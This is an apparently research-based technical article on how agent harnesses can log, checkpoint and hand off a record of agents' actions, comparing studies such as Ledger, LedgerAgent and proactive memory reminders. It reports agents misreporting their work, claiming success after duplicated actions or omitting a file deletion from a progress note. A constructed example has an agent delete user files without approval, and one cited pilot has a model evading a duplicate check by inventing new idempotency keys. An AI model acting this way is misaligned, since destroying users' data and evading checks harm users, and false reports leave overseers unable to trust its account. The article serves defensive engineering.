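The evidence for L3M is a set of formal proofs about individual checks and a test on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, all run with Claude Opus 5. L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and Claude Code solved 59.5%. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap to an untuned harness. The test didn't compare agents with and without the Log, so it doesn't show whether the Log helps an agent recall its actions.

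L3M solved 27.0% of the tasks when it had no shell and could use only tools whose effects the harness could undo or confine in advance. Banning the commands that are hardest to track would make a ledger simpler, but on these tasks it would reduce successes by about a third.

### How much the model sees

The stored entry can be long because it takes up no space in the context. For the model, the harness can reduce it to this:

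```
Call 23: git clean -fdx deleted build/ (1,202 files), settings.local
and dev.db. No copy of the last two. Ran without approval.
```

This takes about 50 tokens. If a quarter of the 140 calls change something and each short entry takes 60 tokens, the complete ledger has 35 entries and takes 2,100 tokens. That is 1.3% of the 160,000 tokens that the full history had already reached by call 90.

In very long sessions, the harness has to select which entries to show. At the same rate, a session of 1,438 calls, about the 99th percentile in the *TraceLab* data, would produce 360 entries and 21,600 tokens. Few people would read that, and a model could easily overlook one line in it. The harness could list irreversible changes individually and give only a count of the others. At the rate of irreversible commands that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, it would list four or five changes in such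 a session, and measuring effects would probably add some that their pattern missed.

The harness also has to choose when to show ledger entries to the agent. It can place the short ledger next to the summary right after a compaction, and it can look up each path the agent is about to write. At call 120, it would find that the agent deleted `settings.local` at call 23. It could then add the line above to the tool's output so that the agent can tell the user before continuing, though the agent may still ignore it. The harness should put new lines at the end of the prompt so that the provider's cached text stays usable.

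### What checkpoints leave out

Many coding agents save copies of files at certain points, called checkpoints or snapshots, so that users can undo changes. Most have gaps that make them incomplete as an action ledger, and several of those gaps apply to call 23.

The main gap in file checkpoints is changes made by shell commands. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes made with its file-editing tools but not those made by shell commands. They also omit most edits by subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) and usually those by other sessions running at the same time. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a similar limit in the company's toolkit for building agents, where checkpoints cover only changes made with three editing tools. Google's *Checkpointing* describes snapshots that Gemini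 CLI takes when the user approves a tool that modifies files. The two tools it gives as examples are both editing tools, and the feature is off by default.

Codex has dropped its undo feature. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* still listed undo as a feature users could switch on. A change dated 27 April removed the snapshots and made the undo command report that it is unavailable, according to *Commit Graph* (2026), a copy of Codex's development history.

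GitHub has changed how rewinding works in Copilot CLI. In the June 2026 documentation, rewinding restored the whole workspace, which reversed the effects of shell commands but also discarded the user's own edits. The September page describes a rewind that restores only the files Copilot changed. That page still carries the old warning about the whole workspace, so it is unclear whether rewinding now restores files deleted by shell commands.

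Copilot CLI captures no file changes for a turn in which more than 500 files change, so it would miss all 1,204 deletions in call 23. Rewinding removes the later messages and tool calls from the session but leaves changes to files over 10 MB in place, so a user could end up with a changed file and no record in the session of what changed it.

Taking snapshots around every step closes most of the gap. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes an agent that commits the project's files to a separate Git repository after every tool use, including commands. The documentation says these snapshots include files Git doesn't track. If that includes ignored files, the snapshot after call 22 contains both lost files, and comparing it with the next one shows which paths were removed. The snapshots take up storage and, in very large repositories, slow the agent. OpenCode captures files at each model step, but only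 in projects that use Git.

Less frequent snapshots can show that something changed but not which call changed it. Docker's *Snapshots* describes an agent that takes them at turn boundaries, and all 140 calls in the constructed session belong to one turn. Snapshots also differ in which files they cover. Kiro's command-line agent, for example, doesn't track files outside the working directory. A developer can test a particular agent's coverage in a few minutes by creating an ignored file, having the agent delete it with a shell command, and trying to restore it.

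### Effects that a file listing can't show

An email, a push to a remote repository or a change in a shared database doesn't show up in a local file listing, so the harness can record the request and the response, including any identifier that would help find the result later. For a push, it can also record which commit the remote branch pointed to before, so that someone can restore the branch. If the connection drops before a response arrives, the entry should mark the outcome as unknown. L3M can't undo a push or a web request, so it limits which servers the agent may contact.

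Undoing part of a change needs its own entry. On Replit, a platform for building applications with an agent, rolling back a project restores the database only if the user chooses to include it. An entry that contained only "rolled back" would not show whether the database was restored too.

Background processes cause false attributions because they can keep running after the command that started them returns. If the agent starts a server at call 30 and the server writes a file during call 35, the listings will link the file to call 35. The harness can reduce these errors by recording which processes are still running after each call and marking the cause of any change as uncertain while they run.

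The user or another agent may also be working in the same directory. The harness can detect changes made between calls by comparing the listing after one call with the listing before the next, and it shouldn't attribute those changes to either call. This doesn't help with changes made during a call. L3M avoids much of the problem by giving each agent its own working copy of the repository. Copilot CLI uses a simpler check when it restores files, skipping any file whose contents differ from what Copilot last wrote. If several agents write to one log, the harness also has to put their events in order, a problem that Nakajima leaves unsolved.

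### When the model keeps the ledger

A developer could instead tell the model to keep a list of its own changes.

| | Written by the harness | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Based on | The call, its output and file listings | What the model read and what it meant to do |
| Typical error | Misses effects that it doesn't measure | Leaves out effects or describes them wrongly |
| Reason for the action | Missing | Included |
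| Cost | Running time and storage | Output tokens |
| Call 23 | Names both files, but not what they were for | Probably "cleaned the build directory" |

A ledger written by the model needs only an instruction, so it works in a harness that the developer can't modify. The model may also be able to describe effects that the harness can only detect. If a command resets the password of every customer in a database, a file listing shows only that one file changed, while the model can record that the passwords were reset. For requests to remote systems, the model's description may be the only readable record of the request's purpose.

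However, the model writes its entries from the same understanding that led to the action. At call 23 it was trying to produce a fresh build, and unless it checked the output closely, it would record that it had. Later sessions would then treat the note as fact. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override newer evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. Even a note with no false statements can mislead because, as Eisenach and colleagues point out, a model's stated reason for a call may omit where a value came from.

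The harness should therefore write every field that it can measure, and the model should be able to add its reason in a separate field that shows who wrote it. If the model later finds that its reason was wrong, it can add a correction but can't edit the old text. The entry for call 23 would gain one line:

```
purpose:    get a fresh build (written by the model)
```

A reader who compares this line with the list of deleted paths can see that two of the paths were unrelated to the build.

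## What changes when agents are shown their own record

Three studies from 2026 compared agents given an explicit record while they worked with the same agents without one. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* describes Ledger, a software layer that tracks which files a coding agent has read and changed. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, gave customer-service agents a running copy of the database records they had looked up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, had a second model take notes on an agent's work and remind the agent of them.

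| System | What the record contains | Who writes it | How it reaches the agent | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Files read, files edited, commands run | The harness | A short view in every prompt, and a check on every command | Bugs fixed, cost, repeated reads |
| LedgerAgent | Database records the agent has looked up | The harness | The full record in every prompt, and a check on every change | Customer requests completed within company policy |
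| Proactive memory agent | Facts about the task, and attempts with their results | A second model | A reminder when the second model thinks one would help | Command-line tasks and customer requests completed |

### How Ledger works

Ledger sits between a coding agent and the repository. It is ordinary code that makes no model calls, and it keeps three kinds of information:

- Observation records list which files, or which lines of them, a command has returned. Ledger adds a record only when a command succeeded and printed a single file without cutting it short.
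- Change counters show whether an observation may be out of date. Each file has a counter that goes up when the agent edits it, and the repository has one that goes up with every edit Ledger tracks. An observation record stores both values at the time of the read.
- Command records contain each recent command in a standard form, with its category, such as search, test or edit.

Before each model call, Ledger adds a view to the end of the prompt. The view restates the task, names the files the agent edited most recently, and lists what the agent has read, noting whether each reading is current. Ledger replaces the view at every step, so old versions don't pile up and the cached text above the view stays usable.

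When the model proposes a command, Ledger compares it with the record. It then either runs the command unchanged, skips it and points the agent to an earlier result still in its context, or runs it and adds a comment to the output that the action may repeat earlier work.

The following example, which is invented, shows how the counters work:

| Step | Counter for `app.py` | Repository counter | What Ledger does |
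|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads `app.py` | 0 | 0 | Stores the read with both values |
| It edits `routes.py` | 0 | 1 | Marks the read as possibly out of date |
| It asks for `app.py` again | 0 | 1 | Can point to the first output, since `app.py` itself hasn't changed |
| It edits `app.py` | 1 | 2 | Keeps the mark |
| It asks for `app.py` again | 1 | 2 | Runs the command |

Ledger skips only commands that inspect or search, because these change nothing. If the agent repeats a test without having edited anything, Ledger runs the test and adds a comment, since there may be a good reason to repeat it. Ledger also limits how often it intervenes in a task, allows any command it can't interpret, and allows a read if the agent asks again after Ledger has pointed it to the earlier output.

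### More bugs fixed at lower cost

The researchers tested Ledger on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where the agent must fix a reported bug in a Python project and succeeds if the project's tests pass. They used the Codex harness and mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness in which every action is a shell command.

| Harness and model | Tasks solved without Ledger | With Ledger | Cost | Model calls | Repeated reads |
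|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% | 64.2% | −28.9% | −11.7% | −24.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 81.0% | −31.8% | −31.9% | −35.1% |
| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% | 78.2% | −24.4% | −17.9% | −6.1% |

All three improvements are statistically significant, but they are net figures. With GPT-5 mini, the agent with Ledger solved 59 tasks that the plain agent failed, and failed 19 that the plain agent solved. Each version attempted each task once, so some of these changes in both directions are due to chance.

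Agents made fewer repeated reads with Ledger mostly because their runs were shorter. With MiniMax M2.5 on mini-swe-agent, the agent asked for 19 repeated reads per 100 model calls without Ledger and 18 with it. In Codex the rate rose from 20 to 23, and with GPT-5 mini it fell from 18 to 16. These counts include requests that Ledger answered by pointing to an earlier result, so they measure how often the agent asked to reread a file. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the agents did better because they stopped rereading files.

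Ledger would have let `git clean -fdx` run at call 23, because it checks commands for repetition, not for harm. It would have recorded the command, but the view doesn't list commands. The view also omits some changed files, because Ledger uses names and extensions to exclude scratch files and backups from its modification record. That makes sense for fixing bugs, where such files are clutter, but a backup may be the only copy of something the user needs. Ledger wouldn't have added a comment at call 120 either, because that call repeats nothing.

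The rule for skipping commands also doesn't cover repeated changes. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) analysed 1,897 blocks of code that failed after at least one call that changes data, and found that agents rewrote the code and made those changes again in 70.6% of cases. Ledger could at most add a comment about such a repeat, and it might not detect one in rewritten code.

### LedgerAgent and the last known state

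Customer-service agents look up records, such as reservations, and change them within company rules. LedgerAgent stores every record that a lookup returns under a fixed name, such as `orders.1234`, and adds all the stored records to the prompt at each turn, alongside the conversation. Only successful lookups update the stored records, so after the agent changes an order, the stored copy stays out of date until the agent looks the order up again. This rule is meant to keep the agent's assumptions out of the stored records.

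Before a change goes through, the harness checks it against the stored records, using rules a developer has written as code. There are 10 rules for airline tasks, 12 for retail and 6 for telecom. The check can allow the change, send it back with a reason, or refuse it.

In one retail task, a customer wanted a credit-card refund for an order she had paid for with a gift card. The agent agreed and proposed the refund. The check rejected the proposal because the rules permit refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The agent explained this, the customer accepted, and the second attempt went through.

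Uddin and colleagues gave each agent four attempts at every task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first without LedgerAgent and then with it.

| Domain | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 69.0 → 74.0 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 57.5 → 70.6 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 33.6 → 58.1 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 90.8 → 76.5 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 81.8 → 74.8 |
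| Telehealth (20 tasks) | 15.0 → 25.0 | 20.0 → 27.5 | 18.8 → 28.8 |

The average gains over the four domains were 3.4, 4.7 and 7.3 points. These averages give the 20 telehealth tasks as much weight as the 114 telecom tasks. With every task weighted equally, the gains are about 1, 3 and 8 points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested only on airline and retail tasks, gained 12.2 and 15.5 points.

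The agents also became more consistent. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all four attempts rose in ten of the twelve combinations of model and domain. In telecom, GLM-5 succeeded in fewer attempts overall, but the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 50.9% to 62.3%.

The record itself may have caused the fall in telecom. In that domain the simulated customer can also change the shared state, but the record keeps the value the agent last looked up. An agent that trusts an outdated value may see no need to act. This would fit the remaining telecom failures, since in 98.7% of them the agent never took a required action. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the policy check could also be responsible.

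LedgerAgent's record describes the world as the agent last saw it, not what the agent did. In the refund example, the harness logged the completed return in a history, but the part of the record shown to the model lists only looked-up data. If the same rules applied to files in the constructed session, and the agent had read `settings.local` before call 23, the record would still show the file's contents after the deletion, because a failed read updates nothing. The agent might then be able to restore the user's settings, but only by luck, since the record would not show that the file was gone. `dev.db` would not appear at all unless the agent had opened it.

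### Reminders from a second model

The proactive memory agent works alongside the acting agent, which stays unchanged. At every step, the second model reads the task, the last eight messages and its own notes, and then does two things:

1. It updates the notes through fixed commands. The notes contain facts about the task and its environment, attempts with their results, and a private status summary that the acting agent never sees.
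2. It decides whether anything in the notes would help with the next step. If so, it writes a short reminder, which appears only in the acting agent's next prompt. Otherwise it stays silent.

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, although a lookup had shown an ordinary membership. When the agent worked alone, it paid compensation because of the claim. In the run with the second model, the agent received a reminder to rely on the verified record.

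In their main tests, Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and τ²-Bench. τ²-Bench is a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and three of LedgerAgent's four domains also come from it.

| Benchmark | Acting model | Solved alone | Solved with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
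| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The larger gains occurred where the second model was stronger than the acting one, so part of the benefit may come from the stronger model's better judgment, passed along in the reminders. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, the gain was two tasks out of 85 and seven out of 278. The method also requires extra calls to a large model at each step, and a weak second model can make results worse. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B in that role lowered the average score on another set of terminal tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, the same model raised it to 0.734.

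Of the three designs, this one comes closest to what the agent needed at call 120. The notes include past actions, and the second model could send the relevant note just as the agent was about to write default settings. But like any ledger that a model writes, the notes can leave actions out. Wu and colleagues describe notes about failed commands, successful fixes and ruled-out hypotheses, so a routine clean-up that worked might not be recorded.

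### Records tested on short histories

None of the three studies reports a compaction. In Ledger, the average prompt was 12,000 to 25,000 tokens (input tokens divided by model calls), and the average run took 18 to 60 calls. A few runs may have been much longer, but most were far below the 160,000 tokens at which the constructed session was compacted. LedgerAgent keeps the whole conversation in the prompt alongside the record. Wu and colleagues mention that a harness may shorten the history, but do not report that theirs did.

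The improvements therefore concern agents that overlook what is still in their context. An explicit record could be more useful after compaction, when it may hold the only copy of a fact. But Ledger would also have to rerun many commands it could otherwise skip, because it skips a command only if the earlier result is still visible. The view could also mark a file as read and up to date when the agent can no longer see its text. The agent might then rely on a vague summary of the file instead of opening it again.

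### Success counts and unnoticed damage

The three studies count each task as solved or failed. On SWE-bench Verified and the coding part of *CompAct-Bench*, damage that the tests don't catch doesn't affect the result. The customer-service benchmarks are stricter because they also check the final database, and a wrong change there can fail the task. But the score is the same whether or not the agent noticed its mistake.

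An agent's claim of success isn't enough to tell whether it noticed a mistake. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulated network faults that can make an agent repeat an action, such as charging a customer. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Measuring whether an agent noticed requires comparing its report with the damage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) made this comparison for agents that had no ledger.

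Showing an agent its history may not be enough to prevent false reports. When Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, inserted the true activity log just before the final report, false reports in one class of cases fell only from 80% to 71%.

### Content, position or blocking

Ledger's improvement could have at least three sources: the information in the record, the record's place at the end of the prompt, and the commands that Ledger prevents. The researchers ran each half of the system separately on mini-swe-agent.

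| Version | GPT-5 mini: solved | GPT-5 mini: model calls | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax M2.5: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 281 | 10,100 | 379 | 30,200 |
| View only | 320 | 8,900 | 385 | 21,300 |
| Command check only | 321 | 10,800 | 402 | 29,200 |
| Both | 321 | 8,900 | 405 | 20,600 |

The paper credits the command check with most of the additional fixes and the view with most of the savings. The view does account for most of the savings in calls with both models, but the check accounts for most of the additional fixes only with MiniMax M2.5. With GPT-5 mini, the view alone and the check alone were within one task of each other, and combining them added no fixes. The view blocks nothing, so blocking can't be necessary for the gain with that model.

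With MiniMax M2.5, the agent solved 17 more tasks with only the check than with only the view. The paper gives no significance test for this. If the two versions had different results on about 50 tasks, as the plain agent and the full system did, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in fifty. The six-task gain from the view alone could easily be chance.

Besides blocking some repeated commands, the check gives the agent information. When it skips a command, it returns a message saying where to find the earlier result, and when it lets a repeat through, it adds a comment that the agent may be repeating itself. The agent gets both messages just as it proposes the repetition, so the check may help mainly by providing information at the right time. Saved effort is unlikely to explain the improvement for GPT-5 mini, which fixed 40 more bugs with the check but also made more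 calls.

Checking whether an action has already taken effect can also reduce duplicates, even if the agent isn't shown a record. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that makes this check in the external system before retrying a failed call. On one task with frequent faults, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20%.

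Every version with a view put it at the end of the prompt, so the effect of position is unknown. The view also restates the task, so some or all of GPT-5 mini's gain might come from a reminder of the task at the end of a long prompt, and the list of files might contribute little.

LedgerAgent's telehealth tasks had no policy rules, so any improvement on them must come from showing agents the stored records. Scores rose by 7.5 to 10 points, but with 20 tasks, that is only one and a half to two tasks per model. In the other domains, agents always had the records and the policy check together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

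Wu and colleagues took their system apart on τ²-Bench, with Sonnet 4.5 as the acting model.

| Version | Tasks solved (of 278) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent alone | 153 | 55.0% |
| All notes shown at every step, no reminders | 163 | 58.6% |
| Reminders without stored notes | 169 | 60.8% |
| Full system | 170 | 61.2% |
| Notes, with a reminder at every step | 171 | 61.5% |

Showing the agent all the notes helped less than selected reminders did. But reminders worked almost as well when the second model kept no notes and saw only the recent messages. The two versions differed by one task, which means little because the study's two tables differ by two tasks for the full system alone. Wu and colleagues argue for the full system using an average that weights the three domains equally, on which it scored 64.3% and the version without notes 61.0%. That lead comes from the 50 airline tasks,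 of which the full system solved 39 and the version without notes 31. In telecom, the version without notes solved ten more tasks than the full system.

It is therefore unclear whether the stored record is what makes the reminders work. Their timing and a second opinion from a strong model could explain most of the gain on this benchmark, where conversations are short enough that recent messages often contain what the agent needs.

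Separating the possible explanations for Ledger would take at least three more versions:

1. A view that only restates the task would show how much of the gain depends on having a record.
2. The same view at the start of the prompt would test its position, at the price of losing the cached text.
3. A check that comments on every repetition but never skips a command would show whether blocking adds anything.

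For a session like the constructed one, the most informative version would replace the list of files read with a list of deletions and other changes the agent can't undo. None of the three studies tested such a list.

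## Passing the record of actions to a new session

In the studies of explicit records, each agent kept its own history from start to finish. Compaction usually preserves the original instruction and the latest messages, but after a handoff the new session lacks even these unless the old session or the harness passes them on. The new session may also run on a different model. If the old session crashed, the old agent had no chance to write a closing note.

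*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports tests in which agents recovered from a brief interruption only if they could resume the same call. They recovered from the loss of a running process, as happens when a crash ends a session, only if its state also existed outside that process.

### Handoff or compaction

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as its context filled, and that compaction didn't fix this. The company's harness therefore cleared the context entirely and started a fresh agent with a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" on that model. Both findings come from the company's own testing, and *Scaling Managed Agents* gives no success rates for compaction or context resets.

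The coding agent Amp replaced compaction with a feature called handoff, then later reversed the change. Amp's *Handoff (No More Compaction)* argues that compaction loses information and encourages long, unfocused sessions in which summaries pile up on summaries. With handoff, the user stated a goal for the new session, and Amp drafted a prompt and a list of relevant files that the user could edit. The announcement contains no measurements. In *Amp, Rebuilt*, Amp (2026) announced that it had removed handoff and brought compaction back because current models handle it well. As evidence, the post reports that users complained when compaction was off for a day, and it quotes one beta user. Its figures cover processor and memory use.

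The best argument for an explicit handoff is that a person can read it. In a 2026 post on slhck.info, a developer complains that after compaction in Claude Code it was hard to see what the summary had kept and what it had dropped. But a readable note can still fail to mention that the agent deleted something, and neither company reports whether the next session had a record of what the agent had done to the user's files in the previous one.

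### What the new session receives

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post, took inspiration from human engineers. According to a talk write-up from AI Engineer, a first agent uses the user's request to create a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a script that sets up the project. Each feature in the list has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. The list is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite a list in that format.

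Other systems pass on the transcript. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores a log of all events outside the harness, so that a new harness can fetch it after a crash and resume from the last event. The model can also read selected parts of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark with research runs of 12 to 24 hours, uses a cruder method for some agents. It pastes the old transcript into the new session's prompt and cuts it to 140,000 characters if necessary.

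In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much such material helps a successor agent. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, froze the repository, and had a successor continue with one of four kinds of information. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, counting both the model's actions and the tools' outputs. The interrupted agent was always Qwen.

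| The successor received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| The full log as well | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| A free-form summary as well | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Notes with fixed fields as well | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

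Every kind of record saved the successor a lot of work but had a smaller effect on success. The full log produced a statistically significant gain in success with all three models, while the two kinds of notes did so only with Devstral. The success rates also overstate how much the successors did, because at 61 of the 181 points the repository already contained a working solution. At the 110 points with ordinary unfinished work, successors solved 14 to 24% of tasks with only the repository and 24 to 28% with the most helpful record.

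Passing on the log makes the first prompt longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. The log still reduced total tokens by half or more, because the successor explored less. In the study, a model wrote the notes from the log after the interruption. A harness can do the same after a crash if the log survived.

The fixed fields include changed files, test evidence, uncertainties and rollback risk, so call 23 might have appeared under rollback risk. The study can't show whether it would have, because the score depended only on the project's tests.

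### The constructed session continues

After call 140, with all tests passing, suppose the agent writes a progress file and the user opens a new session the next morning to add an export page. The progress file contains this:

```
Done
- Requested change to the application (all tests pass)
- Application starts with default settings
To do
- Export page
```

Every line in the file is true. The agent in the new session reads it and then the commit history, which contains the code change but never included `settings.local` or `dev.db`. It starts the application, which finds no database and creates an empty `dev.db`, as many development set-ups do. The agent then adds a few sample rows to have something to export.

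| Where the second session can look | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Its own context | The progress file and the new request |
| The commit history | The code change |
| The project directory | A working `settings.local` and a `dev.db` with sample rows |
| The first session's transcript | The deletion, if it searches for it |

Both file names are now back in the directory, so even comparing it with a list of file names from before call 23 would show nothing missing. The agent in the first session saw a test fail, which might have made it suspicious. The agent in the new session sees an application that starts normally, so it has no reason to open yesterday's transcript.

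Starting a new ledger for each session would make the problem worse, because the ledger's first file listing would include the default settings, and anyone who replayed it would mistake them for the user's own. The harness should therefore keep one ledger for the whole project and label each call with its session.

The progress file itself needs only one more line, and the line belongs under "To do":

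```
- Tell the user that session 1, call 23 deleted settings.local
  and dev.db. Neither has been restored.
```

A list of completed features has no obvious place to record damage, such as a deletion. If the agent lists the deletion as an open task, the entry stays in the file until somebody deals with it.

### What a subagent returns

The same loss can happen within a single session when an agent delegates work. For example, according to Real Python, each of Amp's subagents gets its own context window. The main agent typically sees the subagent's final message but not its tool calls.

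If the main agent had asked a subagent for a fresh build, the subagent would have run `git clean -fdx` and might have replied "The build is clean and compiles". The main agent would have lost the names of the two deleted files at call 23 because they would never have entered its context, so a better compaction summary couldn't have helped.

The harness can fix this by attaching the subagent's ledger entries to its reply, or at least the entries for irreversible changes. This also helps when a subagent crashes halfway through a task, because the main agent would otherwise receive only an error and might send a second subagent to redo the whole task.

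### Before the new session acts

A successor that trusts its record too much can do worse after a record of success than after a record of failure. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents just after they wrote to a database in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They kept the tool's success message or replaced it with a failure message, and separately kept or removed the change in the database. A new run then continued from that point. The table shows how often the new run completed the task, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

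| | Success message in the record | Failure message in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |

The accurate message was better in both cases, and a false report of success did more harm than a false report of failure. The researchers tested eight models, and the pattern was clear in six. They created the mismatches on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often records are wrong in practice.

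A second benchmark tested successors to agents that had stored a wrong value. When the record kept the mistake and a note gave the correct value, the successor got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% when the note contained no information. Rewriting the record as if the agent had stored the correct value lowered the successor's accuracy on the remaining items from 50% to 44%. A handoff record should therefore keep the mistake and add the correction next to it, as an append-only ledger does.

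The receiving session can guard against a wrong record by working in this order:

1. Read the ledger, including the entries from earlier sessions. The entries for irreversible changes and for unfinished calls matter most.
2. Compare it with the environment. For files, the harness checks whether each path is in the state the last entry describes. For remote services, it asks the service.
3. Settle every call that has no stored result. The session can look up the outcome, repeat the call in a way that can't duplicate it, or ask a person.
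4. Only then continue with the task.

The harness can do most of the first two steps itself and put the result in the first prompt. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar method, grounded resume, which shows the agent the actual state of the tools that the interrupted step had used. KC and Budathoki likewise prompted successors to treat the notes as historical evidence and inspect the repository first.

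In the second constructed session, step 1 would find call 23. Step 2 would show that `settings.local` is still the file the agent wrote at call 120 and that `dev.db` is missing, provided the check ran before the application started.

### An invoice sent twice

Step 3 is the hardest. For example, a billing agent asks a service to send the September invoice. The service sends it, but the machine running the agent crashes before the reply arrives. The to-do list still contains "send the September invoice", so the next session sends it again.

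*ResearchGym* saves the transcript after each turn, but according to its description, the transcript can contain tool calls without results after a crash. A harness that drops these calls to tidy up the conversation would remove the only sign that the first invoice may have gone out.

To fix this, the harness logs the intended action to disk, waits until the entry is safely stored, and only then makes the call. Databases have long used the same technique, called write-ahead logging.

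| Time | What happens | What the ledger contains |
|---|---|---|
| 16:02:10 | The harness logs that it is about to send invoice 2081 | An intention |
| 16:02:11 | The billing service sends the invoice | An intention |
| 16:02:12 | The agent's machine crashes | An intention |
| 16:20:00 | A new session starts | An intention without a result |

If the harness logs only completed calls, a crash could leave an action with no entry. If it logs each call before running it, a crash could leave an entry for an action that never took place. The second error is safer because the successor can check whether the action happened. The successor should read an entry with no result as "outcome unknown", not "failed".

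Checking whether the invoice was sent is not fully reliable. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a search can come back empty because the service never received the request, is still processing it, or has sent the invoice but not yet listed it. Repeating the request is right in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

Li measured the difference in simulated services, where the faults occurred within a single session. When the service had completed the action but its reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked whether it had happened, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, the same models checked, found nothing, repeated the call and duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

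Waiting before the check helps if the delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a two-minute wait raised the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84% with an hour's wait. A handoff often includes some waiting, such as the 18 minutes in the example, but the successor can't tell whether that was enough unless the service guarantees a maximum delay.

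### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent or harness sends with a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. The successor therefore doesn't need to know whether the first request for invoice 2081 went through. It can send the request again with the original key, and the customer will get only one invoice.

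When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. In 432 cases, an agent repeated a delayed request with its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the repeat.

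A successor is especially likely to make up a new key because it doesn't know the old one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running on Qwen3-32B, transfer money through a simulated bank, then restored the session to a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all ten trials, the agent paid again with a new identifier, and the bank accepted it as a separate payment. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The experiment is small, and its agent resumed from an older context while a successor starts with none, but both lack a record of the payment.

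Zheng and colleagues also found that none of the 12 agent frameworks they examined guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once. All 12 had reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls, in most cases repeated actions such as emails sent twice. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often.

Even agents that still have their history make up new keys. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* describes a small pilot in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to label each operation with a key. The system flagged the model three times for repeating finished work, and each time the model got around the check by using a new key. The paper also cites a study called Rubicon, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after a crash.

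The harness should therefore create the key and store it with the intention:

```
intention:  session 4, call 57, 16:02:10
            send invoice 2081 to customer 318
key:        send-invoice-2081
result:     none stored
```

Recalculating the key from the request is risky after a handoff. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* builds the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content and the approximate time, which works for a quick retry by the same agent. But a new session may have a different identifier, word the email differently or act an hour later, and any of these changes produces a new key.

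A key based on content alone has the opposite fault, because it can block a repetition that the task requires. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* tested this on recorded runs. Content keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strict the comparison was. In 30 runs, they would also have matched necessary actions, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied. An invoice number avoids both problems because it identifies the operation however the agent words the request.

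### Where logging and keys don't help

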